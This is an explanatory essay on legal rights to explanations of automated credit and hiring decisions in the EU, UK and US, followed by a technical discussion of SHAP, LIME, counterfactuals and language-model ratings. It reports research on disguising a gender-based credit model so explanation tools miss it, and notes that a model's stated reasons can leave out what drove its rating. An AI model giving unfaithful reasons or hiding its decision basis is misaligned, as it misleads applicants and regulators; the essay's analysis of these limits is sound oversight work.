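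Mostowy (2022) argued for the opposite view on the basis of Article 22, which gives people the right to contest automated decisions. The designer can hardly contest a rating if she doesn't know that she got one. But some national courts required less. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases. Under those rulings, the designer might have learned that steady income weighs heavily in the bank's decisions, but not that she was refused the loan for lacking it.

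### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR ties this right to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. That left a gap when one company, such as a credit agency, calculated a score and another, such as a lender, acted on it. The agency could say that it hadn't made a decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score was calculated.

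On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The designer doesn't need this judgment, because no person took part in her refusal. It may matter more for the bank's job applicants. If the recruiter reads only the first 20 of 200 ranked CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 180 people. The judgment's reasoning applies here, although a court might treat a ranking that a bank produces for its own recruiter differently, because SCHUFA sold its score to other companies. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) adds that regulators count human involvement only if the person can change the decision and considers all the relevant data, and the recruiter considers no data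 about those 180 applicants.

Evans and colleagues also point out that whoever decides how to use the personal data must give the explanation, even if another company built the technology. The bank makes that decision for both systems, so it must explain them both.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The CJEU ruled on the resulting dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

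CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how her score was produced. That decision was final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the company had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

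The Vienna court found clear signs that the company's information was false as well as vague. The score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. If she had believed the explanation, she would not have known what to contest.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also said CK should get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had actually used the rule it described. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

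### What the Court required

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The bank therefore couldn't meet its duty by sending the designer the model's weights, even if it had them. But its points table is intelligible, because she can check the three lines of arithmetic herself. The CJEU also held that complexity doesn't release an organisation from the duty to explain, so the bank can't reply that nobody understands how language models work.

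The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, but left that decision to the Vienna court. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, appeals to companies because they can produce one without explaining the model's internal workings.

The word "actually" sets the judgment's most demanding requirement, that an explanation be faithful to how the decision was made as well as easy to read. CK's case shows why a readable but unfaithful explanation is worthless. The company had sent her a good result, and the CJEU held that it had to explain why this differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

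The judgment does less to help people check whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if a company could give false information without anyone finding out. The CJEU confirmed that people may see their personal data and check that it is correct, but it did not grant CK the expert's list of other people's scores. She can compare an explanation with what she knows about herself, but she will usually need an authority or a court to find out whether it describes the real calculation.

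### When the company pleads a trade secret

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method secret. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

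This is a sensible compromise, since an official bound by professional secrecy can read a formula without passing it on to competitors. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the bank doesn't have the model's weights. The authority can also demand information from a company that processes personal data on the bank's behalf, as the model's supplier probably does. But the explanation given to the designer would rarely depend on the weights. She would learn more from the bank's own instructions, points table and saved ratings, and it would be hard to argue that disclosing a rating of 2 would help a competitor much.

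The procedure is also so slow that few people would see it through over a phone contract, as CK did. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after CK won a final decision in Austria, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### The newer rights on credit and AI

The new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for an explanation if the check of her creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. As Górski notes, this is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an officer confirm each result. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give her own view, ask for a person to step in, and request a review.

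Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of serious decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. That seems right for consumer loans, but the Consumer Credit Directive excludes mortgages. If a loan officer uses a score but exercises real judgment in deciding on a mortgage, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply either, and Article 86 could apply instead.

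| Right | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone makes a serious decision, or someone draws strongly on its score | An explanation of the procedure and result, a human review and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer's credit check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation of the logic, risks and effects, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |
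| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a serious decision on a listed high-risk system's output | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |

Article 86 matters most for hiring, where a recruiter often makes the final choice. It requires less than one might expect. A bank could tell an applicant that its software ranked her 143rd of 200 and that the recruiter read only the first 20 CVs. This describes the system's role quite well, but doesn't explain why she came 143rd. It is debatable whether the "main elements of the decision" include the reasons for her rank. I expect courts to rule that they do where rank alone determined the outcome, since the explanation would otherwise leave out the decision's only real element.

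### When Article 86 starts to bind

On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The amendments did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

But Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, in section 1 of Chapter III, is the rule that makes listed systems high-risk. So until 2 December 2027, there are arguably no such systems for Article 86 to cover. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore conclude that Article 86 in practice applies only from that date. Someone could object that Annex III is a plain list, so anyone can see that it includes CV ranking without consulting Article 6.

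The exemption for systems already in use also supports the later date. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, lawmakers moved the exemption's cut-off date along with the deadline, and every system in use today predates December 2027. The later date is therefore more likely, although only a court can settle the question.

The exemption seems to cover the whole act, including the right to an explanation in Article 86. If the bank's CV ranking qualifies for the exemption, rejected applicants might not have that right. They would have to rely on the GDPR and persuade a court that the ranking was the real decision.

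### A proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, in a package separate from the AI amendments. The article currently bans solely automated decisions with serious effects, except in cases such as when a contract makes them necessary. The proposal would instead permit these decisions under similar conditions. It would also clarify that a company can automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it.

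The amendments of July 2026 changed the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act still contains a clause that leaves the GDPR unaffected. Any change to Article 22 therefore depends on the separate package. The proposal would make it easier for the bank to automate its lending, but would keep the designer's rights to contest the result and have a person review it.

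### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whatever technology they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered.

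The American duty is lighter in one respect, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It might be enough to give the designer "steadiness of income" as the reason. She would then know what to ask about, but not that a rating of 4 would have got her the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers Regulation B, issued guidance on AI in 2022 and 2023. *Pramana* (2026) summarises the 2023 circular, under which "the model rejected you" is not a sufficient reason and ticking a box on the agency's sample form can't replace the actual one. *Pramana* treats the circular as current, but Darapaneni and colleagues write that the agency withdrew its circulars on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal doesn't remove the duty to give the actual reason, which comes from the statute and Regulation B, and both still stand. A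 lender can no longer use the circular to predict what the agency will object to, but it would be unwise to go back to ticking the nearest box. The sample form offers "temporary or irregular employment", for example, but in the designer's case a model gave her description a 2 and nobody established that her work was irregular.

States are adding their own rules. Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. A 2024 Colorado act would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how much AI had contributed to it, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect. A bank should check its notices against SB 26-189 itself, because many published summaries still describe the 2024 act.

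California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply with the main duties by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs and lending. People can ask how the technology works and what the outcome was in their own case. State privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules will matter more for the bank's hiring than for its lending. The rules let a business leave trade secrets out of its answer. In the EU, the company must show them to an authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

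### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Evans and colleagues explain that the act lifts the default ban on solely automated decisions, except those involving sensitive categories of data such as health. People keep the right to be informed about the decision, to make representations, to get a person to intervene and to contest the result. Evans and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the government planned to bring these provisions into force around the end of that year.

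The reform gives British companies more freedom to automate decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, but their explanations must be just as good as before. Evans and colleagues also cite guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that distinguishes the reasons for a result from information about who is responsible for it. Saying who is responsible is easy and useful to the designer, who otherwise may not know whether to write to the bank, the credit bureau or the model's supplier.

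### Explanations that comply without helping

Several researchers argued in 2026 that a company can satisfy these laws without helping the person it refused. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". He argues that engineers developed most explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and that a list of weights means little to an applicant. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog essay, also reports a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. A bank shouldn't assume that a method meets its legal duty because a technical paper says so.

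Górski wants companies to give a justification, meaning reasons that are based on the facts, the law and the contract and that the applicant can dispute. We expect a judge to give written reasons, not a description of brain activity, and a judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case. By the same logic, the bank should be able to say why a quiet January makes the designer's income too unsteady for this loan.

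Górski is right that the applicant needs reasons she can argue with. But the bank could write an excellent justification for a rating the model gave for some other reason, such as her short sentences. The justification would then not describe the procedure "actually applied". Górski's position is milder than his title, since he doesn't propose dropping technical explanations entirely. But he does suggest that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. A model that can write convincing reasons for a correct refusal can probably do so for a wrong one too. A justification would be more valuable as a check before the bank sends the letter. If an officer can't justify a rating of 2 under the bank's own criteria, the bank should change the rating.

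*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that finding an error in a model is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong, because most models make errors somewhere. Suppose an explanation shows that the model would have rated the designer higher if she had fewer clients. That looks like a mistake, but the mistake may be in the hypothetical rating, and her actual rating could still be right. This is a fair warning to applicants, though such an odd result would still be a good reason for an officer to look at the case again.

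Counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested, can also hide mistakes in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls them an inefficient tool for finding such errors. Suppose an applicant has a rating of 4 in the bank's points table and debts that take 10% of his income. He has never missed a payment, but the credit bureau has wrongly recorded one, so he loses 20 points and gets 48 − 10 = 38. The bank could truthfully write that he would have got the loan with a rating of 5, which would have given him exactly 50 points. He would then try to make his income look steadier, although correcting the record would be enough to get him the loan, with 58 points.

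The paper proposes letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. This applicant could ask what would happen without the missed payment and see at once what had gone wrong. The idea works less well for the designer's free text. She might discover that the words "long-term contract" raise her rating, but applicants who have no such contract might discover this too, so the bank would have to verify the new facts before acting on them.

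Others have responded to the criticism by trying to improve the explanations. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that would tell an applicant which conclusions she can safely draw. Writing a card requires proving a mathematical guarantee about the explanation and then putting it into plain language. This is easy for the points table, where any rating of 4 or 5 gets the designer the loan if her other figures stay the same. No one can guarantee nearly as much about how the model will rate a reworded description.

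*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies the properties that the AI Act's explanation duties call for and ranks methods by how well they provide those properties. The ranking can help a bank choose a method, but a method's high rank doesn't guarantee that any particular letter explaining a decision is true.

### Two letters to the designer

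The law professor Nita Farahany gives her students three explanations for a refused loan. One lists the model's technical specifications, and another says that the AI looks for patterns. Everyone prefers the third, which says that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 47% exceeds the limit of 43%. Farahany's example is clear partly because the rule is simple. The designer's case is harder because the bank's refusal depended on a rating that it can't fully explain.

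The following letter would not be sufficient:

> Thank you for your application. We assessed it with an advanced AI system that considers many factors, including your income and payment history. Unfortunately, you did not reach the score we require. We cannot give details of the calculation because our scoring method is confidential.

The letter doesn't tell her which facts counted or how close she came. It mentions her payment history, which was in her favour, so she might waste time trying to improve it. It also presents confidentiality as a final answer and doesn't mention that she can contest the decision.

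A better letter might read:

> We refused your loan application on 12 March because you scored 34 points and needed 50. You received 24 points for the steadiness of your income, which we rated 2 out of 5, and 20 points for two years without a missed payment. We subtracted 10 points because your debts take 10% of your income. The income rating decided the result. An AI model produced it from your description of your work: "I design packaging for three food companies, and January is usually quiet." No employee read the description before we refused your application. If your other figures had stayed the same, a rating of 4 would have given you 58 points and the loan. With a rating of 3, an employee would have read your description. Paying off all your debts would have raised your score only to 44. We cannot say for certain which words led the model to choose 2. In our tests, it rated 18% of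 self-employed applicants lower than our staff did. You can tell us if any of these facts are wrong, and you can send us contracts or invoices and ask an employee to assess your income again without the AI rating. The lending department is responsible for this decision, and you can also complain to the data protection authority.

She can check every figure in this letter, and she knows that sending her contracts is more likely to help than repaying her debts. The error rate gives her a good argument for a new assessment. Without it, she would have no reason to suspect that the model is less accurate for people like her, though a bank's lawyers might want to remove it.

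The sentence about what the bank doesn't know is honest, but it is also the part of the letter most open to challenge. The CJEU did not accept complexity as an excuse, and a court could find that the bank has explained its points table but not the rating that decided the case. Before sending the letter, the bank could change parts of her description, see how this affects the rating, and tell her what it found. It could also have an officer immediately assess her income from scratch, so that the letter would give the officer's own reasons.

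## Measuring which inputs drove a decision

The bank can explain its points table to anyone because an applicant's total is the sum of a few separate lines. Many lenders instead train a scoring model on past loans, and in such a model the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a good income may count for less if it looks unsteady. The bank can still run the model repeatedly with different figures to estimate how much each input contributed (feature attribution) or find a change that would have reversed the refusal (a counterfactual explanation).

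Suppose the bank replaces its points table with a trained model that has three inputs: monthly income (I), monthly debt repayments (D) and the language model's rating of how steady the income looks (S). A typical applicant earns €2,600, repays €300, has a rating of 3 and scores 600. A self-employed roofer earns €2,800, repays €900 and has a rating of 2. He scores 540, and the bank refuses him because the pass mark is 580.

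### Dividing up the shortfall

The roofer scores 60 points less than the typical applicant. To see where the gap comes from, the bank can start with the typical applicant's figures and swap in the roofer's, in every possible combination:

| Roofer's figures used | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| I | 610 |
| D | 560 |
| S | 590 |
| I and D | 580 |
| I and S | 590 |
| D and S | 530 |
| All three | 540 |

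How much the rating costs him depends on when the bank swaps it in. If the rating comes first, the score falls by 10 points, from 600 to 590. If it comes last, the score falls by 40, from 580 to 540. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players, is the average over all the orders:

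| Order of swaps | Income | Debt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, S | +10 | −30 | −40 |
| I, S, D | +10 | −50 | −20 |
| D, I, S | +20 | −40 | −40 |
| D, S, I | +10 | −40 | −30 |
| S, I, D | 0 | −50 | −10 |
| S, D, I | +10 | −60 | −10 |
| **Average** | **+10** | **−45** | **−25** |

The three shares add up to the 60-point shortfall. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula, which produces the same averages without listing the orders:

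Φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

- j is the input whose share we want, and d is the number of inputs, here 3.
- J is a set of other inputs, and |J| is how many it contains. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(J) is the score with the roofer's figures for the inputs in J and the typical applicant's for the rest.
- The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

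For the rating, this gives 1/3 × (590 − 600) + 1/6 × (590 − 610) + 1/6 × (530 − 560) + 1/3 × (540 − 580) = −25.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists four attractive properties of Shapley values. Three of them are that the shares add up to the whole gap, that two inputs with the same effect get the same share, and that an input with no effect gets zero.

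SHAP, the popular software version that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, fills in the missing figures from many past applicants instead of one typical applicant, then averages the scores. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them.

The software can fill in the missing figures in more than one way. In the version that Günther and colleagues study, it draws them without regard to the known ones, so it may pair the roofer's €900 repayments with an income of €1,000, a combination that hardly any real applicant would have. The version in Popoola and Sheppard's survey averages only over people who share the known figures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this second version can give a large share to an input the model never uses. An inspector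 should therefore ask a bank that says it "used SHAP" which version it used.

The shares also depend on the comparison the bank chooses. If it compared the roofer with a typical successful applicant who scores 640, the shares would have to add up to −100, and their proportions could change too.

### A straight line near the applicant

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Freiesleben, Meding and König, describes another common method, LIME. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the roofer's application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula, a weighted sum of the inputs, that matches the model's scores as closely as possible near his figures. The weights in the formula are the explanation. They might show that each extra €100 of repayments lowers his score by about 8 points.

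A straight line is a poor approximation of a model with sharp bends, so the result can depend on how much the copies differ from the original. The software also generates the copies randomly, so two runs on the same application can give different weights.

### Searching for a change that reverses the refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised counterfactual explanations in their article *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual answers the question that the CJEU raised in CK's case, how far different data would have changed the result. In the strict form, the software looks for the smallest change v to an applicant's figures x that leads to a different decision c:

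minimise ‖v‖, subject to c(x + v) ≠ c(x)

The table of scores already contains two such changes for the roofer, though not necessarily the smallest. He would get the loan with typical repayments, which would give him a score of 590, or with a rating of 3, which would give him exactly 580. A smaller cut in repayments, to €420, would be just enough if the score rises evenly as repayments fall from €900 to €300. An income of €3,600 would also be enough if every further €200 adds 10 points.

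The bank could therefore write three different letters, all of them true. One would say that his repayments were €480 too high, another that his income was €800 too low, and the third that his rating was one grade too low. Which change is the smallest depends on how the bank weighs a euro of debt against a euro of income or a grade, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that it is contentious whether anyone can sensibly define a measure for comparing them. A bank that preferred not to discuss its language model could choose a measure that ensured the letter always mentioned debts. It would be fairer to list all three changes.

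Most software searches by trial and error and stops at a change that works rather than the smallest one, so a second search may produce different advice.

The Shapley shares would be a poor substitute for this search, because they divide up the gap between the roofer and the typical applicant and don't measure what he would gain by changing one input. A better rating would bring him to 580, since a poor rating counts against him more when his debts are high. But the rating's share is −25, so he might conclude that a better rating would bring him only to 565, which is too low to get the loan.

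### What the numbers leave out

Like the points table, these methods don't explain why the language model gave the roofer a 2, because the scoring model receives only the number.

The methods also describe the effect of changing the figures, which can differ from the effect of changing the roofer's circumstances. The software can raise his income and hold everything else fixed, but he can't. If he takes a warehouse job for the winter, his income rises, but his description of his work also changes and the language model rates him again. If he borrows to buy a second van, his repayments rise too. By the time he reapplies, the bank may also have retrained the model. Freiesleben and colleagues add that good advice should improve the applicant's real chances of repaying as well as his score. Paying off a debt probably does both, but rewording his description to get a 3 from the language model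 only raises his score.

The methods also don't show whether the refusal was right. Freiesleben, Meding and König, three researchers in Germany, have proved that people can't use counterfactuals, LIME or Anchors to tell whether a decision about them was wrong. Anchors looks for a short rule under which similar applicants nearly always get the same decision. The researchers believe that other methods, including one based on Shapley values, have the same limit, but they haven't proved it. SmarterArticles describes their result more broadly, reporting that the most popular explanation methods "cannot, by their mathematical nature" tell people whether a decision was wrong.

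The proofs support the paper's warning that an odd explanation may point to a mistake about somebody else, even assuming that common sense is right. If LIME shows that the roofer's score would rise if he asked for a larger loan, this proves only that the model's estimate is wrong for somebody similar to him. If a counterfactual or an Anchor contradicts common sense, the model must make a wrong decision, not just a wrong estimate, about somebody similar, but that person still need not be the roofer.

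Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend other kinds of evidence. One is evidence that the model used wrong data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Another is evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can show her earlier drafts, and the roofer could show signed contracts for winter repairs.

Their most original suggestion is to train several models. Say the bank trains its scoring model 20 times on the same data, changing only choices that don't affect overall accuracy, such as the random starting point. Thirteen of the models refuse the roofer and seven approve him. The data support only one of these decisions, so at least seven of the 20 models are wrong about him. The bank picked its own model by the same process and has no reason to think it better than the rest, so it should put the chance that the refusal was a mistake at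 35% or more.

This is much better evidence than an odd-looking explanation, and it takes little compute for a model with three inputs. The bank can't retrain the language model, though. It could compare ratings from several providers, but agreement between them would be weak evidence that the 2 was right, because Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes.

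### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had encountered this disagreement. One recalled that a bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

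To measure how common this is, the researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, on four datasets. One was a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven inputs each, and another was a table of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. On a neural network trained on the defendants, ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed even more about the loan applicants, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of the picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two other methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

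Some disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A share of −45 for debt and a loss of 8 points per €100 can both be correct. But when data scientists in the study were asked which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, 86% of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know. A bank with conflicting explanations could send the one that is easiest to defend. It would be sensible to choose the method in advance, write down why, and use it for every applicant.

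A company can also manipulate explanations on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a credit model that decided purely by gender, then disguised it. LIME ranked a harmless input as the most important one, in place of gender, for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. An authority that suspects discrimination shouldn't rely on the company's explanations. It can change the gender in real applications and see whether the decisions change, or compare outcomes between groups.

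Explanations can still give reason to suspect unfair treatment when outcomes alone would not. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for a protected characteristic. Both are approved, but the explanations show that the model penalised one more heavily for debt and gave the other more credit for income. Popoola and Sheppard nevertheless conclude that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model treats groups fairly.

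### Why a share doesn't give the direction

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the roofer can't, in general, infer from income's share of +10 that earning more would raise his score. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the average. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each input gets the share it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks, both have these properties.

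If a model's only input is income, completeness requires income's share to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. A share of +10 therefore means only that he scores 10 points above average. More income will help him if the score rises steadily with income, but will hurt him if the score peaks at €2,700 and then falls, and the share can be +10 in both cases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models exist for any number of inputs, as long as the models are flexible enough to behave differently away from the applicant's own figures.

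They state the result in terms of a test. Someone sees the shares and has to say whether the score rises or falls as income increases. The test's specificity is its chance of being right when the score rises, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when the score falls, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the shares gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, which reaches this limit. So no way of interpreting the shares is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

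A theorem about the worst case doesn't prove that SHAP fails on the bank's model. For a points table, where every extra grade adds 12 points, the shares give the right direction. But the experiments suggest that the problem is common. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared what the shares implied with what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. These networks were small by current standards, but there is no obvious reason why larger ones would be easier to explain.

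The bank can test directly whether more income would help the roofer by running the model with incomes of €2,900, €3,000 and so on. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to detect that a model reacts to an input at all, assuming its output can't change faster than its inputs. Under their formula, detecting a 1% reaction to a 5% change with over 90% certainty takes five runs for one input and roughly 20,000 for ten inputs that vary together. Even 20,000 runs of a small scoring model take little time.

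Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might decide in other cases more than the decision alone does. SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size. Counterfactuals are also uninformative if all anyone knows about the model is that its output changes smoothly. Both become informative once limits are set on how complex the tree is or how fast the output can change. The bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by also guaranteeing, for instance, that a higher income never lowers the score, but it would have to build the model so that this is true.

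Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, is due to speak about the legal consequences in December 2026. The NeurIPS abstract for her talk, *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* (2026), questions the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context.

### Ten methods marked against the AI Act

A company still has to choose a method, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, by Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, is meant to help. The researchers collected 30 surveys covering over 100 methods, kept the methods that appeared in at least ten surveys, and scored each of the ten methods they assessed from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers then revised every one using the technical literature.

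They also read the AI Act to decide which properties each article requires, with a weight of 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision, SHAP's marks look like this:

| Group | Property | Mark | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Includes only inputs that matter | 5 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | Leaves out only inputs that don't matter | 5 | 1 |
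| Robustness | Similar cases get similar explanations | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness | Hard to manipulate | 4 | 0.5 |
| Complexity | Uses few inputs | 3 | 1 |

Each mark counts as a fraction of 5. For Article 86, SHAP's weighted averages are 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity. Their mean is 0.80, which puts SHAP ahead of Anchors (0.68) and LIME (0.40). SHAP also ranks first for the instructions that providers give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

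The full marks for faithfulness are hard to reconcile with the impossibility result, which Sovrano and colleagues don't discuss. The first mark is partly defensible, since one version of SHAP gives zero to an input the model never uses. The second isn't, because an input can matter a great deal and still get a share of zero. In the model with income as its only input, income gets zero for anyone whose score equals the average. The 4 for resistance to manipulation also looks too high, given that SHAP failed to put gender first for 85% of applicants in the test. Sovrano and colleagues would reply that the marks only compare methods with one another, and LIME did do worse in that test.

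The researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held. But they didn't vary the marks, which matter more. If SHAP got 2 instead of 5 for leaving out only unimportant inputs, and 2 instead of 4 for resistance to manipulation, its score for Article 86 would drop to 0.66, below Anchors and both counterfactual-style methods on the list.

Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. Their list of properties is probably the more lasting contribution, because different explanations need different properties. SHAP can correctly report how the roofer's figures compare with other people's, but to write a letter advising him what to change, the bank should search for counterfactuals and check each one by running the model.

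### When the input is free text

All of this is harder for the language model's rating, because the roofer described his work in sentences, not a short list of figures. He wrote: "I've repaired roofs for eleven years. It's slow from December to February, but I've never missed a rent payment." The bank first has to decide what counts as an input. If each word counts as one, the description has 19 inputs and over 500,000 combinations, and a 60-word description would have more than a billion billion. Each combination requires a separate request to the supplier, and the bank would have to repeat each request because the model can answer the same one differently.

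There is also no typical description to compare his with, so the software usually deletes or masks words. This can produce text that nobody would write or that means something else. If the software deletes "never", the roofer admits to missing a rent payment. The rating may then fall sharply, which gives "never" a large share, although the word means nothing without the rest of the sentence.

The evidence on how the methods perform on text is limited and not encouraging. Krishna and colleagues tested the six methods on a model that sorted news sentences by topic, with each word as an input, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten was in the same position on both lists. The model was an older type than today's language models, so the exact figures may not apply to them. Four of the six methods also need access to the model's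 internal numbers, which the bank doesn't have.

The bank would learn more by rewriting the description the way a person might, changing either the facts or the style but not both. It could run each version 100 times and get results like these:

| Version of the description | Runs with a rating of 3 or more |
|---|---|
| As the roofer wrote it | 22 |
| Adds that he has a signed contract for winter repairs | 83 |
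| Same facts in longer, more formal sentences | 61 |

The second row is a useful counterfactual. The bank can tell him that proof of winter work would probably change the result, and an officer can check the contract. The third row reveals a fault, since only the writing style has changed. The bank should not advise him to write more formally, because his style has nothing to do with whether he can repay a loan.

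By Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, the third row still doesn't prove that his own rating was too low. Two descriptions with the same facts should get the same rating, so the model is wrong about at least one of them, but it may be rating the formal version too high. The bank would need an officer to read the description and decide what rating the facts deserve.

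## Asking a language model for its reasons

The bank could also ask the model why it gave the roofer a 2. The reply might be that he has little work from December to February, which sounds reasonable, and an officer might have written the same. But that reply leaves out his writing style, which also affected the rating in the bank's test. The bank needs to know how far it can trust such a reply before putting it in a letter.

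### Reasons before the rating and after it

If the bank tells the model to think step by step, the model writes a chain of thought and then the rating. The model calculates the rating from all the text so far, so the chain of thought can affect it. If the bank asks for reasons after the model gives the rating, those reasons can't have affected it. The model produces them like any other text, by predicting what should follow the file, the rating and the question.

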